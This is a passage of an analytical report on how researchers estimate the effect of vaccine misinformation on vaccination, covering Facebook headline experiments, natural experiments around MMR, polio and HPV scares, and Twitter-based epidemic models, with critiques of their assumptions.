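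The political scientist Brendan Nyhan objects to calling the *Tribune* story misinformation, according to an article on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The same article cites a 2023 survey in which 150 misinformation experts often disagreed about what counts as misinformation, and a study in which fabricated news made up only 0.15% of what Americans read and watched. Allen and Rand argue for a broad definition in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*. They accept that fabricated stories are rare and seen mostly by a small minority, but note that one in five Americans refused a COVID-19 vaccine. If misinformation means anything that leaves people misinformed, they argue, it is common and influential. They acknowledge that researchers who study misleading but true material are more easily accused of bias.

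The broad count can also register harm when accurate news about a vaccine's risks lowers people's intentions to get vaccinated for good reason. If a newspaper reports a real side effect and some people in the group most at risk of it decide to wait, the method counts this as harm. The experiments measured how much a headline changed people's intentions, but not whether it made their picture of the risk more or less accurate. Researchers could test this by also asking participants how likely they thought a serious side effect was, then comparing their answers with the actual rate.

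Neither count measures disinformation either. According to Michigan Public, accounts that regularly raise doubts about vaccines shared the *Tribune* link. Some of them may have meant to deceive. The broad count includes their posts along with those of people who shared the news in good faith, and a count of flagged links omits both. The 0.05 points are the better basis for estimating the effect of fabricated claims. The 2.3 points suit an estimate of the effect of all discouraging links, and an analyst who uses them should not describe the result as the effect of false claims.

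### Where the estimate could be wrong

Like most of the earlier experiments, these made people look at the material, whereas people on Facebook may scroll past a headline in a second. The advertising study gives some idea of how much this matters. Athey and colleagues analysed 819 experiments in which Facebook and Instagram randomly showed or withheld pro-vaccine adverts during ordinary use, then questioned people between four and 48 hours later. Favourable answers rose by 0.55 points on average. Willingness to get vaccinated rose by 0.1 points, which could easily have been due to chance. The comparison is rough because adverts from health organisations are very different from alarming news. But if headlines also have only about a third of their survey effect in a real feed, the 3.2 million falls to a little over one million.

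The survey results could also understate a headline's effect on Facebook, because participants didn't see the comments around it. Allen suggests in the *El País* article that a headline like the *Tribune*'s can be devastating in an anti-vaccine group, where commenters tell people what to conclude from it.

Adding up effects across views is riskier because it requires assuming that someone's eighth alarming headline is as damaging as the first, and that the effect of a headline seen in January lasts until the person decides in April. Suppose that half of the 400 million views went to a tenth of the users. Each of those people would have seen between eight and nine sceptical links, and at 1.3 points per view their intentions would have fallen by 11 points. If only 5% of them had planned to get vaccinated, a fall of that size would be impossible. In the first experiment, the effect did not vary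 significantly with people's earlier intentions, which is some reassurance, but those participants saw one item each.

The choice of links also affects the total. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) points out that the 46-fold comparison covers only links that the model predicted would lower intentions. Links that encouraged vaccination do not offset them, so the 2.3 points are not the net effect of vaccine news on Facebook, which might even have been positive. This selection can also inflate the estimated harm, because a harmless story is counted if the model wrongly predicts a negative effect but left out if it wrongly predicts a positive one. Even a small average error of 0.1 points over 400 million views comes to 400,000 people, more than three times the entire estimate for flagged links.

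The audience for flagged links was small partly because Facebook showed them to fewer people once fact-checkers had flagged them. The company was also removing anti-vaccine posts. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) finds 51% fewer posts on anti-vaccine pages and 63% fewer in anti-vaccine groups than earlier trends projected, although the drop in engagement did not last. The 0.05-point estimate therefore applies to false links on a platform that was trying to suppress them. On a platform that made no such effort, the same links might have reached many more people.

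The data also leave out photographs, text posts and videos uploaded directly to Facebook. Allen's team therefore treats the total as a lower bound, which is fair with respect to missing content but does not account for errors that would make the total too high. The omission could also distort the 46-fold ratio. Newspapers mostly post links, while someone with an invented claim can just as easily put it in a picture or a video, so the data may under-represent false content.

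Orsi draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same results. Orsi argues that an effect of under five points makes misleading content a relevant cause of vaccine hesitancy but not the main one, and that blaming it can distract from clinics that open only in working hours or vaccines that people can't afford. The two readings are compatible, because a fall of 2.3 points is a small part of the gap between actual and full vaccination but still amounts to millions of people in a country the size of the United States.

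This evidence all comes from one platform in one country, during three months when the vaccines were new and many people were still undecided. The ratio could be very different for the measles vaccine, since most parents already have a view on it, or on a video app where people see little newspaper content.

### The data that a repeat would need

Researchers could repeat the experiments and ratings for any vaccine, but the viewing figures are much harder to get. Van der Linden says in the *El País* article that applying the method to other subjects depends on continued access to such data. That access has become less certain since the study. In August 2024, Facebook's owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts, but only for public posts, and it is open only to approved researchers at universities and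 non-profit organisations. Since October 2025, EU law has allowed approved researchers to request unpublished data from the largest platforms, but only to study risks within the EU, so it would not cover a study of American users. Meta also ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025, so new links there no longer get the flags that the 46-fold comparison depends on.

Some researchers have asked volunteers to share their browsing records instead. Using records from 2016 to 2019, Guess, Nyhan and colleagues estimated that 84% of Americans visited a web page about vaccines each year and that 18.5% visited a vaccine-sceptical one. This method needs no permission from a platform, but it misses headlines that people scroll past without opening. It would probably have missed most of the 54.9 million counted for the *Tribune* story.

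## Using natural experiments to see whether actual vaccination falls

The headline experiments measured what people said they would do, and the Facebook estimate relied on an assumed rate to convert those answers into missed vaccinations. Vaccination records make the conversion unnecessary. After several large vaccine scares, researchers compared the records of families probably most affected by the scare with those of families probably least affected, and each time they found that uptake had fallen.

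### How the comparison works

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. In the earlier example, a misleading television report reaches one valley but not the next. Clinics in the two valleys might record these invented figures for measles vaccination.

| | Year before the report | Year after the report | Change |
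|---|---|---|---|
| Valley that received the report | 92% | 87% | −5 points |
| Valley that did not | 90% | 88% | −2 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −3 points |

Vaccine uptake fell by five points in the first valley, where people saw the report. It also fell by two points in the second valley, where nobody saw it, perhaps because of a vaccine shortage. The estimated effect of the report is the difference between these falls, which is three points. Looking only at the first valley would overstate the effect as five points, and comparing the valleys only after the report would understate it as one point, because the first valley started two points ahead.

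This is right only if uptake in the two valleys would have changed by the same amount without the report. Their uptake can differ, since a constant difference cancels out. But if uptake in the first valley was already falling, for example because its only paediatrician had retired, the estimated effect of the report will include losses that would have happened anyway. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the report, but they can check whether the gap between the valleys was steady in earlier years.

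| Uptake in the first valley minus uptake in the second | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (after the report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends | +2 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Failed parallel trends | +8 | +5 | +2 | −1 |

Both rows match the first table in years 3 and 4, so an analyst with only those two years would calculate a three-point effect from either row. But in the second row, the gap was already shifting by three points a year, so the report seems to have had no effect.

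Researchers therefore plot the gap for every year and look for a break at the date of the event. They can also let each group follow its own straight-line trend and check whether the effect remains. Neither check is foolproof, because a drifting gap can look steady in a small sample, and data from earlier years can't reveal a clinic closure that happened in the same month as the report.

### The Rimini court ruling

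In March 2012 a court in Rimini, Italy, awarded compensation to a family after accepting that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, had caused their child's autism. Carrieri, Madio and Principe (2019), in *Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news*, believe this was the first time an official body had recognised such a link. The idea dates from a 1998 paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, and large studies had refuted it long before the ruling. Italy's most widely read newspapers reported the ruling, and Google searches for "vaccines and autism" rose by 600%. An appeal court overturned the decision in 2015.

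Anyone in Italy could have heard the news, so Carrieri and colleagues used broadband coverage to separate more exposed regions from less exposed ones. Coverage grew from 15% of households in 2006 to 76% in 2016, but at different speeds in different places. They argue that these differences had little to do with local demand for fast internet, because engineers had to adapt old copper telephone lines, which was harder in mountainous areas. If so, the differences probably also had little to do with what people thought of vaccines. The researchers matched broadband coverage with the vaccination rates of two-year-olds in 21 regions and provinces from 2006 to 2016, adjusting for income and the share of university graduates.

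After the ruling, MMR uptake fell 1.44 percentage points more for every additional ten percentage points of broadband coverage. The 95% range is wide, from about 0.4 to 2.5 points.

The 1.44 points measure a difference between regions, not the ruling's total effect on Italy. Newspapers and television carried the story into homes without broadband, and the comparison leaves out any fall that all regions shared. Broadband coverage also includes households that could have subscribed but never did. The estimate combines the effects of the ruling and everything people then read about it online, true or false, so it does not provide an effect per false post.

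The result held up in several checks. When Carrieri and colleagues allowed each region its own trend, the estimated fall in MMR uptake grew to 1.93 percentage points. Without the adjustments for income and education, it was 1.56. They also repeated the analysis 2,000 times with randomly chosen dates and levels of coverage. The estimates from these random runs averaged almost zero, and the real estimates were at the extreme end of their range.

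With only about 215 observations, the researchers adjusted for time with a single straight line instead of a separate adjustment for each year. Broadband was spreading everywhere during those years, so if the fall in vaccination uptake accelerated nationwide for some other reason, the estimated effect of broadband could include part of that fall. Their graph of earlier trends also splits the regions at each year's median coverage, so a region can move from one line to the other, which makes the graph weaker evidence of parallel trends than it looks.

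The results for other vaccines are harder to interpret. The court blamed only MMR, but uptake also fell by 1.23 points for polio, 1.14 for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and 1.55 for hepatitis B. Parents may have come to distrust all vaccines, or something unrelated to autism may have been lowering vaccination in the better-connected regions. If uptake of another vaccine had held steady, that would have helped rule out the second explanation.

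Only uptake of the vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis, did not fall significantly. Carrieri and colleagues suggest that this was because the Hib vaccine was voluntary while the others were compulsory. This explanation is doubtful, because Italy did not make MMR compulsory until 2017, and Italian clinics commonly give the Hib, polio and hepatitis B vaccines in a single injection. The Hib estimate was a fall of 0.73 points, which may be a noisier measurement of the same decline.

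### The 1998 autism scare in Britain and the United States

Wakefield's paper appeared in *The Lancet*, one of the most respected medical journals, and described twelve children with developmental disorders. The parents of eight of them blamed the MMR vaccine. The paper did not claim to prove a link, but Wakefield told journalists that it would be prudent to give the vaccines separately until further research had ruled out a link.

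Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth (2008), in *Anatomy of a Health Scare*, tracked the share of British children who had received MMR by their second birthday. It fell by two or three percentage points at first and by about eleven in total between the 1997 and 2003 records, then recovered about four by 2005. The Vaccine Confidence Project, a London research group, reports a similar fall, from 92% in 1995 to 80% in 2003, with uptake as low as 58% in parts of London. Carrieri and colleagues cite a British fall of only "over 5" points, which is hard to reconcile with either set of figures.

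The news reached all of Britain, so there was no unexposed region to use for comparison. The evidence that the scare reduced vaccination is mainly the timing. Mothers' confidence in the vaccine fell and recovered together with uptake, and van der Linden, in *Written Evidence (CVX0016)*, to the UK Parliament, says that nobody knows of another explanation for such a large drop. The exact size of the effect remains somewhat uncertain, but an unrelated cause would have had to begin and fade at the same times as the scare.

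Differences between more and less educated parents provide further evidence. Anderberg and colleagues compared 95 health districts and estimated that uptake fell about ten points more among parents who had stayed in education past the age of 18 than among other parents. The more educated parents had been more likely to vaccinate before the scare, but by 2001 they were slightly less likely to. Their uptake was already falling in 1998 and 1999, when BBC News published only 15 online articles on the subject in total, while most of the fall among other parents came after coverage surged in 2001.

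These figures are partly extrapolated, because no district consisted entirely of parents with one level of education. However, a separate survey of children born in 2000 and 2001 confirmed that more educated parents were less likely to choose MMR at the height of the scare. Anderberg and colleagues suggest that educated people absorb new health information faster, including, in this case, a false alarm. An analyst who assumed that false claims mainly affect poorly educated people would have looked for the harm in the wrong group.

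Protection against measles in Britain fell by less than the recorded eleven points. The National Health Service offered only the combined vaccine, but parents could pay for separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines at private clinics. The official records omit these, so some children who appear unvaccinated were immune to measles. We cannot tell from these records alone how much smaller the loss of protection was.

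The American response was much weaker. *Information, education, and health behaviors* (Chang, 2018) compared MMR with other childhood vaccines and found a decline in MMR vaccination in the years immediately after the scare. *The Impact of Vaccine Misinformation* (Tangvatcharapong, 2024) estimates the decline at 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

The choice of comparison vaccine can change this method's estimate severalfold. *Three Essays on the Economics of Child Health* (Vangjel, 2010) contains an early version of Chang's study, written under an earlier surname, that includes several comparisons. MMR uptake was 1.6 percentage points lower in the 2000 and 2001 surveys than in the previous two. It fell by about five points relative to uptake of the fourth dose of the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Among children who had received all their polio doses and all four doses of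 that vaccine, the share missing MMR rose by 1.3 points.

Other events help explain the spread. The US was extending health insurance to more children in those years, which raised uptake and hid part of the fall. In July 1999, American health authorities called for removing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, from childhood vaccines. MMR never contained it, but some of the comparison vaccines did, so parents may have avoided them.

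The scare also reduced uptake of the comparison vaccines. American children are usually due their third polio dose at the same appointment as MMR, so a child whose parent skips the appointment misses both. If the scare lowers MMR uptake by five percentage points and polio uptake by two, subtracting the polio fall from the MMR fall gives an effect of only three points. Chang found such spillovers, so the method can understate the fall in MMR uptake and leave out the harm from the other missed vaccines.

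Overall American uptake had returned to its earlier path by about 2003. Vangjel estimates that uptake again fell further among the children of college-educated mothers, by 1.75 points. In Britain the gap between educated and less educated parents closed after researchers refuted the claim, but Chang found that it persisted in the US. Qian, Chou and Lai (2019), in *Confirmatory Bias in Health Decisions*, report that children of college-educated mothers accounted for a trend towards late vaccination that continued until 2011. Bad news about the vaccine strengthened these mothers' suspicions more than good news reduced them.

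How the effect grows with the amount of coverage is much less clear. In surveys from 1998 to 2001, Vangjel found that each additional local news story was associated with a fall of about 0.2 points in MMR uptake. There was no such relationship over the full period from 1995 to 2006. Many of the later stories reported that the vaccine was safe, and a simple count of stories includes them along with the alarming ones.

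### The television surge of 2007

When Wakefield's paper appeared, parents had some reason to take it seriously. By 2007, several major medical bodies had rejected the link with autism, but American television began to cover it far more often. Parents were suing the federal government over their children's autism, and celebrities had taken up the claim, most famously the actress Jenny McCarthy. Tangvatcharapong counted stories on six networks that repeated the claim without saying that it was false. There were 7.5 a year on average from 2001 to 2006, 33 in 2007 and 79.5 in 2008. (A story counted as half when only one of two readers classified it this way.)

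Nearly every American home had a television, so Tangvatcharapong compared parents by how receptive they were likely to be. The group expected to be most receptive was mothers over 30 with a first-born son. First-time parents are less likely to have settled views on vaccines, and news reports had said autism was more common among boys and the children of older parents. The comparison group was mothers under 30 with a daughter who was not their first child.

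Uptake in the receptive group fell relative to the comparison group by 3.3 points at 15 months of age, the latest age at which US authorities recommend the first dose, and by 4.1 points at 29 months. Some parents therefore delayed vaccination by more than a year, and others may never have vaccinated. The survey collected no data after 29 months, so it can't distinguish long delays from never vaccinating.

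This is a large effect for a claim that anyone could have checked. Only about 7% of children in the two groups had not received MMR by 29 months, so a loss of four points would raise the number of unvaccinated children by more than half. But the receptive group made up only about an eighth of the surveyed children of that age, so national uptake would have fallen by about half a point if nobody else had reacted. Other parents, including those in the comparison group, probably reacted to some extent, which would make the national fall larger. With broader definitions of the two groups, the difference at 29 months was 1.4 to 2.8 points.

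By the 2013–2019 surveys, the gap between the groups at 29 months had returned to its earlier level. Less reassuringly, at 15 months the receptive group was about three points further ahead of the comparison group than before the scare. Television had largely dropped the subject by then, so something else must have moved the groups apart by almost as much as the scare had apparently brought them together. The paper's text describes this later change as statistically insignificant, but its table marks it as significant.

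The groups were also very different to begin with. About half the families in the comparison group were poor, compared with 14% in the receptive group, and the recession that began in late 2007 may have affected the two groups differently. When Tangvatcharapong let the effects of income, education and other characteristics vary by year, the fall at 15 months shrank to 2.3 points. The fall at 29 months stayed at 4.1, so the 29-month estimate is more dependable.

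The estimated fall was only 1.3 points at 23 months, too small to distinguish from chance, but 4.2 points at 24 months. The estimate jumped because the sample changed. From 24 months onwards, it includes only the oldest children in the survey, about half as many as before. The true effect on toddlers could therefore be smaller than four points.

The same study includes a real case of failed parallel trends. Uptake of the chickenpox vaccine, which American children are due at the same age as MMR, appeared to fall by 4.4 points in the receptive group, as if the autism claim had spread to a second vaccine. But the year-by-year gap between the two groups was already changing before the television surge, as in the second row of the invented example. When Tangvatcharapong allowed each group its own trend, the estimate became a rise of 1.4 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

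The MMR estimate at 29 months passed the same test, changing only from 4.1 to 4.7 points, although it became less precise. Vaccination against polio, hepatitis B, Hib, and diphtheria and tetanus showed no sign of falling. Unlike in Italy, the damage seems to have been limited to the vaccine people were talking about.

### Scares that began with something true

In 2011 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city as cover for collecting DNA from the children in the compound. *The Guardian* revealed the scheme in July 2011, two months after American forces had killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban then began a propaganda campaign, accusing health workers of spying and claiming that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

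Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children born at different times in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. Parents in strongly Islamist districts were more likely to hear the Taliban's messages and to believe them. Vaccination rates there fell by 23% to 39% relative to districts with little Islamist support. These are proportional falls, so if 60% of children would otherwise have been vaccinated, the rate would drop by 14 to 23 percentage points, far more than in any of the American studies.

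Such a campaign could also have reduced vaccination by frightening health workers away. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann checked official records and found that vaccination drives had not become less intensive in Islamist districts than elsewhere. Families in Islamist districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a qualified doctor, which suggests that they had lost trust in medicine generally. Vaccination fell more among girls than boys, which fits a rumour that the vaccine would sterilise Muslim girls.

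Polio cases then rose in the districts where trust had fallen. An increase of one standard deviation in support for Islamist parties was associated with 0.8 additional polio cases per district, enough to double the average number. This finding is less certain than the fall in vaccination because it comes from comparing districts year by year and involves few cases.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring disinformation, because an organised group spread false claims to serve its own ends. But the Taliban had an unusual advantage in that the true story about the CIA made the false story about sterilisation easier to believe. The study measures the combined effect of the two stories. In a shorter summary, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) conclude that motivated groups can magnify the doubts that such an event creates, but this doesn't show that the same propaganda would have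 worked without the event.

Denmark's scare over the HPV vaccine also began with girls who really were ill. From 2013, Danish newspapers reported that they had developed fainting, pain and exhaustion after vaccination, and in 2015 a national television channel broadcast a documentary about them. European regulators reviewed the evidence that year and found no sign that the vaccine was responsible. The coverage was more vaccine-sceptical than invented. Uptake fell from about 90% of girls to less than half within a few years, then recovered after health authorities launched a campaign in 2017.

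The media coverage reached all of Denmark, so the fall, like the British one, is measured by comparing vaccination rates before and after it. The fall also overstates how many girls missed the vaccine permanently, since older teenagers could still get it free and many caught up. A delay of two or three years matters less for HPV than for measles, because most girls are due the HPV vaccine well before they are likely to be exposed to the virus.

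### Why the effects do not carry over to anonymous posts

The main estimates differ in what they compare as well as in size, so they should not be averaged.

| Scare | Who spread the claim | Fall in uptake | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1998 | A leading medical journal and the national news | About 11 points | 1997 and 2003 |
| United States, 1998 | The same journal and later the US media | 1.1 to 1.5 points | MMR and other vaccines |
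| United States, 2007 | Television networks, celebrities and families in court | 4.1 points at 29 months | The most and least receptive parents |
| Pakistan, 2011 | A newspaper with a true story, then the Taliban | 23% to 39% | Districts with strong and weak Islamist support |
| Italy, 2012 | A court, newspapers and websites | 1.44 points | Regions ten points apart in broadband coverage |

In all five cases, a source that many parents trusted either started the claim or gave it an audience. But Tangvatcharapong concludes from the American surge of 2007 that misinformation without authority can be as damaging as information that people have good reason to believe. No official body endorsed the claim that year, and the US courts eventually ruled against it, yet uptake fell by at least as much as after the *Lancet* paper.

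The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the 4.1 points apply to an especially receptive eighth of families, while Chang's estimate covers all families. The claim also had authority with viewers. McCarthy's appearances on *The Oprah Winfrey Show*, *Larry King Live* and *Good Morning America* alone reached an estimated 15 to 20 million people, who saw a mother describe her own son on programmes they watched regularly. Holding federal court hearings on a claim also suggests that it is unsettled, whatever the verdict.

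Credibility also depends on the audience. In Pakistan, uptake fell most in districts where many people distrusted the mainstream media and got their news from religious leaders or by word of mouth. Neither the Taliban nor an Italian judge would have persuaded many parents in the other's country. An anonymous account starts with no credibility with any audience, but its posts may gain some when a friend or a local doctor shares them.

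The scares also lasted much longer than exposure to a social media post. British parents heard about MMR for about six years from newspapers, television, relatives and other parents, whereas a participant in a headline experiment sees one to five items from an unfamiliar source. An eleven-point fall in uptake after years of national argument is therefore compatible with a fall in intention of less than two points after a single exposure.

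Researchers also choose which scares to study. The British, Danish and Pakistani cases attracted attention because something had visibly gone wrong, and few economists would study a rumour that had no visible effect on vaccination records. The published effects therefore probably come from the most damaging events. A fairer average would come from studying every vaccine rumour that passed a fixed number of views, whether or not uptake then fell.

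An analyst can still use these results for campaigns that begin with anonymous posts, by separately estimating how likely a broadcaster, court or politician is to take up the claim. Suppose this happens to one campaign in a thousand, and then lowers uptake by two percentage points among 500,000 children due a vaccine. That campaign would cause 10,000 missed vaccinations, an average of ten per campaign launched. The records from Britain and the US give some support for the two-point fall, but the one-in-a-thousand chance is invented. It can't be estimated from these studies because they all begin after the claim has reached a large audience.

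## Linking online exposure to local vaccination rates

Court rulings and television campaigns against a vaccine are rare, but people post false claims about vaccines every day. Several research teams have tried to estimate the effect of these posts by matching social media data with vaccination records, place by place. Some found lower uptake where misinformation was more common, but working out how much of the difference the posts caused is much harder. The most ambitious attempt estimated that 750,000 Americans refused a COVID-19 vaccine because of Twitter, and the same researchers later cut that estimate to 14,000.

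### Correlations between places

In *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal* (2022), Pierri, Perry and colleagues collected 55 million tweets about vaccines from January to March 2021. They identified the home state of about 1.67 million users and the county of about 1.15 million. They counted a tweet as misinformation if it linked to a website on an independent list of low-credibility sources. They calculated the share of each user's vaccine tweets that contained such links, then averaged these shares within each state or county.

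States with more misinformation vaccinated fewer people per day in the week of 19–25 March. After adjusting for Republican vote share, uptake was estimated to be about 20% lower at the top of the range of misinformation than at the bottom. But states with more misinformation also tended to vote more Republican, and with only 50 states it is difficult to separate the two effects.

The county comparison used Facebook surveys on willingness to get vaccinated because Pierri and colleagues had no county vaccination figures. They adjusted for poverty, age, race, rurality, COVID-19 deaths and voting in 548 counties. In mostly Democratic counties, unwillingness was about 67% higher where misinformation was most common than where it was least common (30% of residents compared with 18%). In mostly Republican counties, unwillingness varied much less with misinformation. The researchers suggest that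 it may already have reached a ceiling of around 30% there.

These figures measure sharing, not exposure, and reverse causation is possible because people who oppose vaccines are also more likely to post against them.

*A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates* (Dong, Nixon and Gardner, 2024) used the same measure of misinformation with a different outcome, the share of residents who had not received a first dose by mid-December 2021. It found no significant association in 855 counties after adjusting for more differences between them, including income, education, television news viewing and MMR uptake among kindergarten children in 2019. MMR uptake is especially useful here because it reflects how parents felt about vaccines before COVID-19.

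Both results could be right. If misinformation persuaded people to wait for a few months, it would reduce vaccinations in March but not the total by December. The measure may also have been too noisy for Dong's analysis, which included counties with as few as 50 identified users. The average county scored only 0.39%, and in a county with 50 users, one person who shared nothing but low-credibility links would add two percentage points. Such noise makes a real association look weaker. Dong and colleagues think it more likely that the available data fail to capture what people read than that what people read has no influence.

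Comparisons between countries are harder still to interpret. Van der Linden and colleagues cite an analysis of foreign disinformation on social media in 166 countries from 2000 to 2018. A one-point rise in the prevalence of disinformation, on a five-point scale, was associated with a drop of two percentage points in the average vaccination rate, year over year. *Media Exposure and Its Association With Vaccine Attitudes, Intentions, and Hesitancy*, a 2026 systematic review, describes what appears to be the same analysis but reports 137 countries, possibly because the opinion surveys covered fewer countries than the vaccination records.

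The two points could be a single fall or a fall in every year that disinformation stays high, which would add up to 20 points over ten years. On either reading, other things may change along with disinformation. For example, a country at war may attract foreign propaganda just as its clinics run short of vaccines. The scale also covers foreign disinformation in general, so a high score does not mean that anyone was posting about vaccines.

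### Whether earlier misinformation predicts later hesitancy

If false posts make people less willing to get vaccinated, the posts should appear before willingness falls. Pierri and colleagues checked this with a Granger test, which shows whether one series of numbers helps forecast another. They first forecast each county's hesitancy on a given day from its hesitancy on the previous six days. Then they added the county's misinformation on those six days and measured how much the forecast improved.

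Adding almost any extra data improves the fit slightly, so they also shuffled the misinformation figures at random 10,000 times and repeated the forecast each time. At county level, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand improved the forecast as much as the real data did. At state level about one in twenty did, which narrowly misses the usual standard for significance. Hesitancy rose between two and six days after the misinformation appeared.

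Tweets can predict a fall in vaccine confidence well without causing it, because something else may cause both. Suppose a local newspaper reports on Monday that a nurse collapsed after a vaccination. Opponents of vaccines tweet about it that evening with links to their favourite websites. Other residents hear the story from friends during the week, and on Thursday more of them tell a survey that they are unsure about vaccination. The tweets predict the fall in confidence three days ahead, but the newspaper report caused both, so deleting the tweets would not have prevented the fall.

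A Granger test also gives no useful estimate of the size of an effect. With thousands of daily observations, even a tiny improvement in the forecast can be highly statistically significant. John Bryden, one of the researchers, says in Tech Policy Press that a causal link to vaccination behaviour is difficult to establish but that the results suggest there might be one.

### An epidemic model with a group that refuses vaccination

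Two members of that team, Bryden and Filippo Menczer, then tried to measure the effect itself. Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) combined tweets with county records of COVID-19 cases and vaccinations from February to August 2021. They trained software to recognise tweets that called the vaccines bad, ineffective or, without specific evidence, harmful. It labelled 2.2 million of 26 million tweets as anti-vaccine, including opinions as well as false claims. The software scored 0.74 out of 1 on a standard measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses.

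The researchers did not know who had seen each tweet, so they estimated exposure from retweets. If people in one county often retweet people in another, they probably read many of their other tweets as well. The formula is:

exposure = average number of anti-vaccine tweets in the counties that residents retweet ÷ number of residents

The average gives more weight to the counties that residents retweet more often. Suppose a county has 100,000 residents, and 80% of their retweets are of posts from a second county, which produced 500 anti-vaccine tweets in the past eight days. The other 20% are of posts from a third county, which produced 1,000. The weighted average is 600 tweets, so exposure is 0.006 tweets per resident.

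Dividing by population is a problem because it tends to give small counties high scores whatever their residents read. A county of 10,000 people that retweeted the same two cities in the same proportions would score 0.06, ten times as much, although its Twitter users might see the same tweets. Many small counties are rural, and uptake was lower in rural America for other reasons as well.

The next step was an epidemic model. The standard version sorts people into those who can still catch the disease, those who have it and those who have recovered, and calculates how many move between the groups each day. Bollenbacher and colleagues added a group for vaccinated people and divided those who could still catch the disease into people willing to be vaccinated and people unwilling. Each day some of the willing get vaccinated and others change their minds:

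share of willing people who become unwilling each day = background rate + γₑ × exposure

The parameter γₑ (gamma-e) is how strongly tweets affect residents' willingness to be vaccinated. At the preprint's estimate of 0.21, an exposure of 0.006 would turn an extra 0.13% of willing residents against the vaccine each day.

Nobody recorded how many people were willing to be vaccinated each day, so the researchers inferred it from the pace of vaccination. They tried many combinations of parameters on 400 randomly chosen counties and favoured the combinations that best reproduced the vaccination records. γₑ would be above zero if vaccinations slowed more in counties with higher exposure. Its 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is correct, ran from 0.16 to 0.26.

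In the model, the number of unvaccinated Americans who were unwilling to get the vaccine and could still catch the disease rose from an estimated 86 million in February to 113 million in August. Even the original estimate of 750,000 refusals is less than 3% of that increase.

### Assumptions behind the causal claim

Bollenbacher and colleagues conclude that the relationship is causal. They gave each county its own starting level of unwillingness, which accounts for places that were always more sceptical. But they used one background rate for the whole country, which misses places where scepticism grew faster for reasons unrelated to Twitter, such as local politicians turning against the vaccine in the spring. The Bollenbacher model also has no separate term for politics, although Dong and colleagues found that the Republican vote had the strongest association with being unvaccinated.

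The researchers argue that other influences would have spread along different routes from the tweets. As evidence, they report that retweets between counties do not follow the pattern of Facebook friendships. This is only partly reassuring, because people in two conservative counties a thousand miles apart can retweet the same accounts and watch the same television programmes even if few friendships link the counties.

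As a placebo test, they also shuffled the exposure figures among counties and fitted the model again. The relationship disappeared, which makes a purely national trend an unlikely explanation, because the shuffled data would still contain it. However, shuffling also breaks any link between a county's exposure and its politics, income or distance from a clinic, so the relationship would disappear even if one of those had caused the slowdown.

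A more demanding placebo test would replace the anti-vaccine tweets with tweets from the same network about an unrelated subject. Another would check whether tweets from July appear to reduce vaccinations in March.

Reverse causation is another difficulty. People who are already unwilling to be vaccinated may see more anti-vaccine tweets, so the researchers compared counties with the same estimated level of unwillingness. But they counted retweets over the whole six months. If a county turned against the vaccine in June and its residents began to retweet well-known opponents, those retweets would raise its calculated exposure in February too. Calculating exposure at each point only from earlier retweets would avoid this.

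The model also assumes that exposure is unrelated to how easily people could get a vaccine. It uses one vaccination rate for willing people throughout the country, although that rate can change every six weeks. If a rural county's only clinic opened late or closed early, the model could count the missing vaccinations as refusals. Even nationally, the records were not enough to fully separate a slow rollout from growing refusal. The August 2025 revision of the preprint explains that the researchers therefore had to steer the model towards a plausible vaccination rate.

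Some of their checks were more successful. The results were similar when they let unwilling residents in the model persuade their neighbours. The model also predicted unseen data better than a version in which nobody refuses vaccination. That supports including refusal, but to test the role of tweets, they would need to compare the model with a version in which refusal grows without tweets.

### Why the estimate fell from 750,000 to 14,000

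The journal version, *Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths* (2026), appeared in January. It reported nearly the same effect strength as the earlier version, but 53 times fewer refusals.

| | Preprint, June 2024 | Journal version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the effect (γₑ) | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| People who refused vaccination | 750,000 | 14,000 |
| 95% credible interval for refusals | 572,000 to 926,000 | 11,414 to 16,759 |
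| Additional cases | 29,000 | 545 |
| Additional deaths | 430 | 8 |

Cases and deaths fell in proportion to refusals because both versions multiply refusals by the same risks. About 3.9% of unvaccinated people caught COVID-19 during those six months, and 0.057% died of it. The researchers call the results minimums because the results exclude anyone these people infected and all cases and deaths after August 2021.

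The researchers do not explain the fall. In the August 2025 revision, which already has the lower number, they thank reviewers for highlighting an error but do not describe it. The change in γₑ would reduce the estimate by only about 14%. A much larger cause appears to be a change in the formula, which originally calculated the effect of exposure as a number of people per county and now calculates it as a share of the population.

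A hypothetical example shows how large this error can be. One county has a million people, 100 other counties have 10,000 each, and one unit of exposure makes one person in 1,000 refuse vaccination. That causes 1,000 refusals in the large county and ten in each small one, for a total of 2,000. The original method averages refusals per county, weighted by population, which gives 505. It then applies that average to all 101 counties, for a total of about 51,000. Correcting this error probably accounts for most of the fall from 750,000.

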